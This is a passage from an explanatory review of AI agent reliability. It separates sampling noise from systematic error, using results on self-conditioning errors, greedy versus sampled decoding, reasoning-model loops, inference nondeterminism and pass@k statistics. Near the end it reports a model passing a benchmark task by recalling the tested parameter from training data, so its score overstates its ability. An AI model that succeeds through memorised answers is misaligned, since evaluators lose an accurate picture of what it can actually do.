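The study's practical proposal, a monitor that restarts straying runs, has the same weakness. The monitor would check each run at the 75% mark and restart the third of runs with the lowest overlap. The study estimates that this would raise the success rate among those runs by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%, but it did not restart any runs. The estimate comes from the regression and assumes that a restarted run achieves the same overlap as the agent's successful runs, although a restarted run is another random draw and may fail again. About 49% of all runs on these tasks succeeded, so a gain of 4 or 5 points seems more realistic, and each restart would discard three quarters of a run's work. A monitor in real use would also have no information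 about which tasks have mixed outcomes, and restarting doesn't help on tasks the agent never solves.

### Do errors make further errors more likely?

Experiments can test this more directly, because the experimenter decides which errors the history contains. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

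Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even when the history had no errors, which suggests that the length of the input lowers accuracy. Errors in the history lowered it further. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because a language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, so after many wrong sums it is likely to produce another.

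Sampling may produce the first error, but how the model responds to it is systematic. A tendency to make more errors after the first one matters only if the agent can recover from mistakes, because otherwise the first error has already ruined the run. The agent in the earlier example, which has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps and repairs nine in ten mistakes, succeeds with probability 90%. If its error rate rises to 5% after the first mistake, that probability falls to 80%, so it fails twice as often.

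Not all models are susceptible. Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. They also suggest that the software may help by removing earlier reasoning from the input, so that the model works out each turn afresh. Models without such reasoning improved when they could see only the most recent turns, though this works only if the older ones are no longer needed. Asking models to recheck their totals was less successful, because they made mistakes in the checks and used up the available input length.

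The evidence from realistic agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that agents had kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They did not check how often the same pattern occurs in successful runs.

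Planted errors may also affect a model differently than its own errors do. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned to correct artificial errors in their reasoning but did not become reliable at correcting their own, even though the artificial errors covered the same general range as the real ones.

A later experiment shows that an error can persist without multiplying. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number 400 records in a row, at temperature zero and without extended reasoning. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. When Serval changed one number in the history to 10 more than the true value, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It still added one each time, so by Sinha and colleagues' scoring it made no new mistakes.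 When a reminder of the correct value preceded each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The first error need not be random either, since irrelevant text before each record also made the count wrong in every run.

### Errors that remain in the environment

In these tests an error exists only in the text, so deleting it removes the problem. An agent's mistakes also change files and databases. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the error in the text from the error in the environment in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. Their agents filled in a plan by looking up values and saving them. At 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, they restored the exact situation and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue with different versions of the history. They measured what share of the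 next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

A truthful note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without useful content. When the history falsely showed that the agent had saved the correct value, the score fell from 50% to 44%. A clean history can therefore do harm if the error is still in the database, because the agent loses the evidence that something needs fixing. However, the two edits also differed in other ways, including their position and apparent author, and most continuations hit the 24-step limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the false record itself.

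Agents often notice and repair their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error and in 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Partial recovery was no better than none, at 18.0%. Easier tasks probably account for some of the difference, because errors on them are also easier to repair.

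An error does the most damage when later work depends on it and nothing reveals it. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long tasks in 23 business programs. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a company as a customer in an accounting program. It also filled in the name of a contact person, and the program created an individual customer under her name. The agent then attached two invoices and a payment to this customer. A balance report showed both names and the expected amount, which the agent took as confirmation. The agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the wrong customer type, although the check for the customer itself was worth only one.

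The mistake that spread through the rest of this run probably came from a misleading form rather than an unlucky choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also registered the wrong kind of customer. Three of the nine models compared got it right and three never created a customer, so half of the six that reached the form made the same mistake. Another attempt by the same agent may well go wrong at the same place.

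## Does switching the randomness off show what the agent can do?

Greedy choice, which always takes the most probable action, turns the agent into a different policy built from the same probabilities. This policy can be better or worse than the sampled one, so the difference between their success rates does not measure sampling noise alone.

Suppose an agent makes 100 choices per run and gives its preferred action a probability of 0.9 each time. The chance that a sampled run takes the preferred action every time is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The sampling agent therefore almost never produces the greedy run, which may lead to situations that the agent seldom met in training. The test measures the average loss from sampling, p(π′) − p(π), but it doesn't show how much the sampled runs vary around their average or why one of them failed.

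### Eight video games under both rules

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) applied both rules to the same trained agents. ProcGen is a collection of video games in which a program generates the levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight games for 8 million steps, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Two network designs and three training seeds gave six agents per game, or 48 in all. Each agent then played 384 episodes on new levels, first sampling its actions and then choosing greedily. For comparison, Keshari also measured random play on the same levels, with each of the 15 possible actions equally likely.

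| Game | Random play | Sampling | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In miner, all six agents scored above random play when they sampled and below it when they chose greedily. An evaluator who tested them only greedily would conclude that they had learned nothing useful. In fruitbot, all six agents scored higher when they chose greedily, as did five of the six in bossfight. The differences in starpilot, bigfish and dodgeball were within the noise. Because the effect varies by game, no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

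The random baseline matters most in heist. Each level there is worth either 10 points or nothing, so the agents' average scores mean they completed about 29% of levels with sampling and 5% with greedy choice. Random play completed 32%, so the sampled policy showed no detectable skill on new levels, and greedy choice did worse than chance. Without the baseline, the gap between sampling and greedy choice could be mistaken for a skill that appears only with sampling.

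An agent's preferred actions may do worse than random ones because the agent gets stuck repeating a move. Keshari's agents see only the current picture. If the preferred move leaves that picture unchanged, for example because a wall is in the way, a greedy agent will choose the same move until time runs out, whereas an agent acting at random will eventually try something else. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate the effect of repetition.

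Another possible cause is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In miner, three of them move the agent left. If an agent gives each of these a probability of 0.2 and "up" 0.25, it will go left 60% of the time when it samples, but up when it acts greedily. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions and picking the largest total. The new rule chose a different kind of action on 38% of steps in miner, 61% in coinrun and 73% in heist. Scores did not improve, going from 0.60 to 0.47 in miner, from 3.57 to 2.71 in coinrun and from 0.45 to 0.08 in heist.

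This result is weak evidence that repetition is the explanation. Keshari identified the equivalent actions in situations that random play reaches, and some of them may not be equivalent in situations that a trained agent reaches. The score in starpilot also fell, from 17.89 to 14.70, although the choice of rule should hardly matter there. With six agents, that drop could be due to chance.

The agents had little training, and their action probabilities were widely spread. Greedy choice and sampling converge as a policy concentrates on one action, so the differences may be smaller for stronger agents. In heist, however, the difference remained after longer training. After 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel, the agents scored 6.94 on their training levels with sampling and 3.55 with greedy choice, almost the same as random play (3.54).

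Keshari also read the evaluation code of twelve published ProcGen projects. Eleven test their agents on new levels, and all eleven sample actions when testing agents like the ones in the table. Nine of them don't set this explicitly in the evaluation code. Three inherit it from a default setting, and six reuse the sampling step from training. Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong, and sampling measures the policy that training produced. But the rule for choosing actions can decide whether an agent appears to be above or below chance, as in miner, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

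### Coding agents at temperature zero

Language-model agents show the same dependence on the model. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview with the simpler agent program solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1, the setting its developers suggest, and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between runs was one percentage point at both settings, so chance cannot explain the gap. Testing this agent only at temperature 0 would have understated its solve rate by about a third.

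Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, not a significant difference. But a temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.2. The result therefore doesn't show that the model is insensitive to temperature.

DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding. The original model lost much less, falling from 23.9% at temperature 0.6 to 22.3% at zero with the other agent program. The comparison is loose because both the program and the starting temperature differ, but it suggests that training can affect how much a model depends on sampling. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. The scores don't show what goes wrong at temperature zero, but other experiments suggest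 one possible cause.

### Loops

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often get stuck repeating themselves at low temperatures. Pipis, Garg and colleagues measured how often this happens on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They took 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. An answer counted as looping if it repeated the same 30 consecutive words or tokens at least 20 times.

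Every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures, and looped less as the temperature rose. Most models looped more on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Overall, it looped in 30% of its answers at low temperature, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger "teacher" model whose answers it had learned to imitate. A perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, so they attribute most of the looping to errors in the probabilities that the smaller model learned. In one example, they let the teacher continue the smaller model's text greedily from just before the smaller model got stuck, and the teacher made progress.

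They also prove how such an error can arise. Suppose that a solution can continue with any of n different steps, only one of which is right in a given context, or with a restatement of something already known. The teacher restates with probability s and otherwise takes the right step. If the student cannot tell the contexts apart, it minimises its prediction error by matching the average frequencies:

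π(restate) = s and π(each step) = (1 − s)/n

With s = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time. The student gives that step a probability of 0.14 and restating a probability of 0.3, so under greedy choice it restates. If each new context looks the same to it, it keeps restating forever.

Sampling lets the student escape the loop, but slowly. If any other choice leads back to the same decision, the student needs 1/0.14, or about 7, attempts on average, while the teacher needs about 1.4. The real models behaved similarly. At high temperatures the loops largely disappeared, but the small models' answers were still longer than their teacher's. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" because it doesn't correct the systematic error.

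### Corridors that look alike

Randomness can also make up for missing information, as it did in the three-cell corridor. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) recounts the standard result that an agent needs neither memory nor randomness to act optimally if it sees everything about its environment that matters for what happens next. The result no longer holds when different situations look the same to the agent. Even when it holds, it applies only to the best policy, so the greedy version of an imperfect policy may still perform poorly.

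Imagine two corridors that look identical. Each has a door at both ends. In one corridor the left door leads outside and the right door leads back to the middle, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent without memory starts in the middle of a corridor picked by a coin toss, and has k attempts to get out. If it chooses the left door with probability q each time, then

Pr[success] = ½[1 − (1 − q)^k] + ½[1 − q^k]

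An agent that always chooses left has q = 1, so it escapes from one corridor at once and never from the other. Its success rate is 50%, however many attempts it has. With q = 0.5 and ten attempts, the success rate is 99.9%. If training produces q = 0.51, the agent does almost as well when it samples its actions. Greedy choice turns this into q = 1, and the measured success rate drops to 50%. An evaluator who took the greedy result as the agent's true ability would wrongly conclude that it can't solve half the tasks, when it nearly always solves them with sampling.

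Memory would help more than randomness, because an agent that remembers trying the left door can try the right one next. It then needs 1.5 attempts on average instead of 2. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a proof that deterministic policies can get arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy if they can look back far enough. It also cites later experiments that question how often random policies beat deterministic ones in practice. Language-model agents usually have their earlier steps in the input, so in principle they don't need randomness to leave the corridor. But reasoning models still loop, which shows that having the history is not enough if the model uses it poorly.

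An agent also has reason to stay unpredictable when opponents can exploit a pattern, as in poker. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock with probability 0.34 and paper and scissors with probability 0.33 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins only about one more round than it loses in every 100. The greedy version of the player always chooses rock, so it loses every round to that opponent.

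### A limit on the loss for small noise

For one class of agents, mathematics limits how much switching off the noise can change. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, consider agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints. During training, the agent computes an action and adds random noise to it. Afterwards, engineers often remove the noise and deploy what is left. Let J be the expected total reward, d the number of components in an action, and σ the size of the noise in each component. Then

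|J(without noise) − J(with noise)| ≤ L σ √d

L measures how much a change in the actions can change the total reward, added up over all steps. The result with noise is an average over slightly altered sequences of actions. Each alteration changes the reward by at most L times its size, and the average size is at most σ√d. With L = 5, four joints and σ = 0.1, removing the noise raises or lowers the expected reward by at most 1 point.

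Training with noise optimizes for the policy that works best with noise, which may not be the one that works best without it. Deploying the first policy without noise loses at most 2Lσ√d compared with the second, because the earlier bound applies once to each policy. Montenegro and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss is at least 0.28Lσ√d, so no general bound can be much tighter. Less noise reduces the loss but slows learning. For a target error δ, the amount of experience their theory requires grows as 1/δ³ if the noise is fixed. If the noise must shrink enough for the extra loss to vanish, the requirement grows as 1/δ⁵ or 1/δ⁷, depending on the assumptions.

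The bound depends on small changes in an action having small effects, so it doesn't apply when actions are discrete, like the moves on the cliff and in ProcGen or the tokens in a language model. Even for robots, it may be too loose to be useful in long tasks, because L can grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. For γ = 0.99, that square is 10,000.

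### Why temperature zero still varies

As the Django example showed, a language-model agent's runs can differ even at temperature zero. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with the simpler agent program, the standard deviation of its overall score was 0.7 percentage points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 at temperature zero. Ten runs are too few to show that the spread grew at temperature zero, but it did not disappear.

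The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with the large number, it gets 1234, rounds to 1230, adds 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1238 and rounds to 1240. A language model does a vast number of these additions for each token, and their order affects the last digits of its scores.

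The order varies because a server processes requests in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user cannot see or control. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects another common explanation, that the order varies because the many cores of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a processor, gives exactly the same result each time.

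The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In total there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern with a smaller model. Answers usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference almost no tokens matched at the same position.

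Batch-invariant inference removes this source of variation by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But it is slower. In another test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

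Methods with less overhead are appearing. Gond and colleagues propose a system that generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in small groups with a fixed order of additions, and goes back if a token has changed. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the computations so that their shape doesn't depend on the other requests, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. But *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable arithmetic isn't enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results must also supply the same input each time.

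A run can be repeatable without greedy choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that the software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose numbers look random but are fully determined by its starting state. If an experimenter fixes that state, the model, its input and the arithmetic, a sampled answer is as repeatable as a greedy one. An engineer can then replay a failed run without changing the policy, as long as the environment also behaves as it did before.

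Replaying a run reproduces an unlucky draw as exactly as a consistent mistake, so a repeatable failure isn't necessarily systematic. Always choosing the most likely token on a fully repeatable system makes the two even harder to tell apart, because every task then has a success probability of either 0 or 1. Every failure looks like an inability, even if it depended on a near-tie between two tokens and a slightly different prompt might have avoided it.

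### Is leftover probability the model's fault or the sampler's?

Hydari and Iqbal treat the model, which computes the probabilities, and the decoder, which picks a token from them, as separate parts of the agent. If the model ranks the right action first but gives bad actions some probability, and the agent draws a bad one, the fault could lie in either part. Truncation methods such as top-p illustrate the distinction because they change the decoder but not the model.

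Suppose the file-tidying agent gives the right command a probability of 0.9 and a dangerous one, which deletes the folder, a probability of 0.1, and that the two commands start with different tokens. With a top-p threshold of 0.8, the sampler keeps only the right command, and the folder is safe. With a threshold of 0.95, it keeps both, and the agent deletes the folder in one run out of ten. The model is the same in both cases, so the sampler seems to be the cause of the deletions.

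The case for blaming the sampler is even stronger when the leftover probability is spread thinly over many tokens. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero, and a model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. If nearly all of them are nonsense in context and each has a probability of one in ten million, their combined probability is about 1%. In a 500-token answer, the chance of drawing at least one of them is then over 99%, even if the model ranks a sensible token first every time. A top-p threshold of 0.99 or lower removes them all if the sensible tokens have the remaining 99%. Since changing one decoder setting eliminates the failure, it is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

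On the other hand, the sampler draws actions only as often as the model's probabilities specify. With a better model, the user would not have needed to find a threshold that happens to exclude the dangerous command. Truncation also removes unlikely actions whether they are good or bad. In the example of the student and the teacher, restating has a probability of 0.3 and each of the five steps has 0.14. With a threshold of 0.8, the software keeps four of the steps along with restating, for a total of 0.86, and discards the fifth step. When the fifth step is the right one, its low probability reflects something the model failed to learn, and truncation makes the error worse by preventing the student from ever taking that step.

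Low probability is not a reliable sign of a bad action. In Keshari's eight games, 32% to 66% of the policies' entropy came from actions with identical effects, so much of the randomness was harmless.

Whether a probability of 0.1 for the dangerous command is an error also depends on what the model was trained to do. If one author in ten would have typed the command, 0.1 is the correct prediction for a model that imitates text, but it is still a poor rule for tidying up files. The same probability is harder to justify in an agent that learned from rewards, since each deleted folder during training should have made the command less likely. Even then, the designers may have deliberately kept the probability up with an entropy bonus, which Keshari's training method included.

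Both answers are therefore defensible, and which one is useful depends on what a person can change. For someone who uses an agent through a service that fixes the decoder settings, the decoder is part of the agent, so a lower average success rate due to leftover probability is systematic error. A developer who controls the decoder can test how much it contributes to failure. If a threshold chosen on one set of tasks raises the success rate on another, the gain shows how much the old sampler was lowering it. Any failures that no such setting prevents have to be fixed in the model or elsewhere in the agent.

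## How many repeated runs separate bad luck from inability?

A single failed run can't show whether an agent usually fails at a task, but repeated runs narrow down its success probability p. If the runs are independent and share the same p, the number of successes in n runs follows a binomial distribution:

Pr[c successes in n runs] = C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n−c)

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c runs out of n.

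### What a row of failures rules out

An agent with p = 0.2 fails three times out of three with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Three failures therefore don't show that an agent is unable to solve a task, though they make high values of p implausible. The value of p at which n failures in n runs would have a probability of only 5% is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This upper 95% bound is 63% after three failures, 31% after eight and 10% after thirty. For larger n it is close to 3/n. An evaluator can also choose the value of p that matters and calculate how many runs to make. Ruling out a p of 0.2 or more takes 14 failures in a row, ruling out 0.1 or more takes 29, and ruling out 0.01 or more takes 299.

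No number of failures brings the upper bound on the success rate p down to zero. A language-model agent's true p may not be exactly zero either, because without truncation every sequence of tokens has some probability. If any sequence of commands solves the task, the agent would eventually produce it, though perhaps only after an impractical number of runs. "Inability" is therefore useful only with a threshold, such as p below 0.05. A single success rules out p = 0 if the grader is right, but even eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a p of 0.69.

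When an agent has a mixed record, the natural estimate of p is the observed share of successes, c/n. Milletarì and Kundu stress the difference between this share and the true p in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026). The share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so with p = 0.5 and eight runs its standard deviation is 0.18. An agent can easily solve one task three times out of eight and another five times even if its chance of success is the same on both.

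This reasoning assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states the same condition for its own statistics. If a tool is down all morning, ten failed runs that morning are little better evidence of inability than one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents 20 times per task on business workflows, counts API errors and other system errors as failures, so a low success rate there may be partly due to the service rather than the agent. Evaluators can reduce the problem by spreading runs over several days and recording such faults separately.

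### Solved once or solved every time

Benchmarks often summarise repeated runs with two statistics. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 0.7 probability of success on each independent run of a task, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (pass@3) and a 34% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). A benchmark reports the average of either statistic over all its tasks. With a single run (k = 1), both equal the ordinary success rate.

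pass@k became common in code generation, where software can test many candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes simulated customer service for shops and airlines, introduced pass^k for work in which the agent has to be consistent. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, leaves out pass@k altogether, on the grounds that engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries does. For diagnosing failures, however, both are useful. A low pass@k for a large k suggests that many tasks are beyond the agent, while a low pass^k can also come from tasks that it solves most of the time.

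If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, and n is at least k, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fractions are the shares of all possible groups of k runs in which every run failed, or every run succeeded. Substituting c/n for p in the earlier formulas is simpler but gives a biased estimate. Suppose p = 0.5 and an evaluator makes two runs to estimate pass^2, whose true value is 0.25. With the substitution, the estimate is 1 when both runs succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.25 when exactly one succeeds, which happens half the time. The average estimate is 0.375, so the agent looks more consistent than it is. The unbiased formula gives 1 for two successes and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.25. With 20 runs, the bias from substitution in this example falls to about 0.01.

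The similar names also lead to mislabeled results. An appendix by Shen and colleagues lists pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 for their main agent as 0.63, 0.58 and 0.51. pass@k cannot fall as k rises, so these must be values of pass^k. The agent solved 122 of its 150 tasks at least once, so its pass@8 is 0.81.

### What the gap between them measures

The difference between pass@k and pass^k is the expected share of tasks on which some of the k runs succeed and others fail. For a task with success probability p, the difference is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5.

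Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, run with the agent program it was trained with, has a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five runs per task, the agent would therefore be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% some of the time and 47.1% never. If all tasks had the same success probability of 0.344, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If every task had a success probability of either 0 or 1, both would be 34.4%. The reported figures lie between these extremes, so the tasks differ greatly in difficulty for this agent, but chance still affects the outcome on many of them.

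Bjarnason and colleagues interpret the gap as the extent to which success depends on favourable random exploration. That is reasonable for their experiments, although a mix of successes and failures can also come from randomness other than sampling. The gap also depends on k, because outcomes have more chances to differ over more runs, so we can only compare agents' gaps at the same k. For Devstral-2 with the simpler agent program, pass@5 is 76.2% and pass^5 is 49.1%, a gap of 27.1 points.

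Two agents can even change places depending on the statistic. *Bank-World* gives these results for eight attempts at each of 25 tasks:

| Model | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | pass@8 | pass^2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 68% | 33% | 24% |

The Gemini model solved two more tasks than Opus at least once, but it solved none every time, while Opus solved six every time. Someone who can check the results and retry might prefer Gemini, but someone who has to rely on the first attempt at each of several tasks would probably choose Opus. With only 25 tasks, the difference of two could easily be chance, though the difference of six in consistently solved tasks is harder to explain that way.

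### How failures divide in practice

On Toolathlon's office and software tasks, 2,286 combinations of model and task have three runs each. According to *Capable but Unreliable*, 12.5% of these combinations always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. Of the 515 mixed combinations, 267 had one success and 248 had two. The mixed combinations therefore produced 782 failed runs (267 × 2 + 248), compared with 4,455 from those that always failed. About 15% of all failures were on tasks that the same model solved in another run.

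For Qwen3.6-27B, the main agent of Shen and colleagues, the share was the roughly two fifths given earlier, or 41% by the exact counts for its 150 tasks:

| Successes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 28 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 77 |

Shen and colleagues also tested a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same tasks. It never solved 65 of them and always solved 14. It had mixed results on 71, compared with 45 for the stronger agent, but these mixed tasks account for only about a third of its failures.

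It would be wrong to conclude from 15% and 41% that chance matters almost three times as much in programming. The models and tasks differ, and so does the number of runs. A task that looks impossible after three runs can turn out to be mixed after eight, but a mixed task stays mixed however many runs follow. The share of failures on mixed tasks is

(pass@k − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1)

and pass@k can only rise with k. The eight-run counts make it possible to calculate what an evaluator would have seen, on average, with fewer runs of Qwen3.6-27B:

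| Runs per task | Always solved | Never solved | Mixed | Share of failures on mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 24% | 16% | 25% |
| 5 | 56% | 21% | 23% | 33% |
| 8 | 51% | 19% | 30% | 41% |

With three runs, the share would have been 25%, much closer to Toolathlon's 15%, and with more runs it would probably rise above 41%. Labels such as "consistently solved" also depend on the number of runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives that label to tasks that an agent solves in all n runs. A task with p = 0.9 gets the label 73% of the time after three runs and 43% of the time after eight. Variance as a share of total error is less sensitive to the number of runs, if the estimator corrects for it.

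Qwen3.6-27B failed 28 tasks in all eight runs, but it might have solved some of them with more attempts. For a task with success probability p, the chance of no success in eight runs is (1 − p)/(8p) times the chance of exactly one. Eight tasks had exactly one success. If they all had p = 1/8, this ratio would be 0.875, and about seven similar tasks would be among the 28. With p = 0.05 the number would be 19, and with p = 0.25 it would be three. Eight runs per task are too few to distinguish a p of 0.05 from one of 0.25, so we can't tell from the counts how many of the 28 tasks the model would have solved.

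The counts are more useful for deciding whether to try again. If the runs are put in random order, this agent succeeds on its next run 17% of the time after one failure, 7% after three and 3% after seven. These rates are far below its overall success rate of 68% because most of its failures are on tasks it rarely solves. The 7% rate is also far below the 63% bound after three failures, because the bound allows for the least favourable case on a single task, while the rate is an average over all the tasks in this collection. On a new collection with more tasks near p = 0.5, a retry would be more likely to succeed.

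### When the task or the grader is at fault

A task that an agent never solves may be impossible for any agent. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a method that checks for this. AIProbe generates many versions of an environment, each with a start and a goal, and runs a search program on them. The program can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's policy or the agent's model of the environment. If the search finds a way to the goal and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If the search finds none, it records an environment error.

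Mehta and colleagues tested an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. On average, about 6,815 of 10,000 random configurations had no safe route, and the agent made no errors on the other 3,185. A failure count alone would have wrongly suggested that the agent was incompetent. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model, it failed on about 2,138 of the configurations that had a safe route. The share of impossible configurations depends heavily on the environment. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, only about 25 of 10,000 configurations were impossible.

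AIProbe does not separate sampling noise from systematic error. It assumes that each action has a fixed effect and counts any failure on a feasible task as an agent error, so an agent with p = 0.9 would be classed as defective whenever it had an unlucky run. Repeating the agent's runs on the feasible tasks would fix this. Unlike many agents, the search can also try a route in the simulator and back up if it ends badly, so it may find a plan that no agent could have chosen with the information it had.

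Programming tasks have no such search program, but they do come with a human solution that passes the tests. This proves that some solution exists, not that an agent could work out what the tests require. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

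- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for type hints in diagrams, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The original fix for one task had solved three separate problems, but the description mentioned only one.
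- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Such flaws also affect tasks that an agent sometimes solves. Suppose an agent fixes the diagram problem correctly every time but calls its function `get_annotation` in only one run out of ten. Its recorded success probability will be 0.1, even though none of the nine failed runs contains a real mistake, because the random choice of name decides the result. Regrading wouldn't reveal the problem, because a test that wrongly rejects a solution will reject it again. The 46 consistent regrades in Shen and colleagues' study show that the grader was repeatable, not that its verdicts were correct.

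A single success can also be misleading, because it may show that the model saw the answer during training rather than that it can solve such problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

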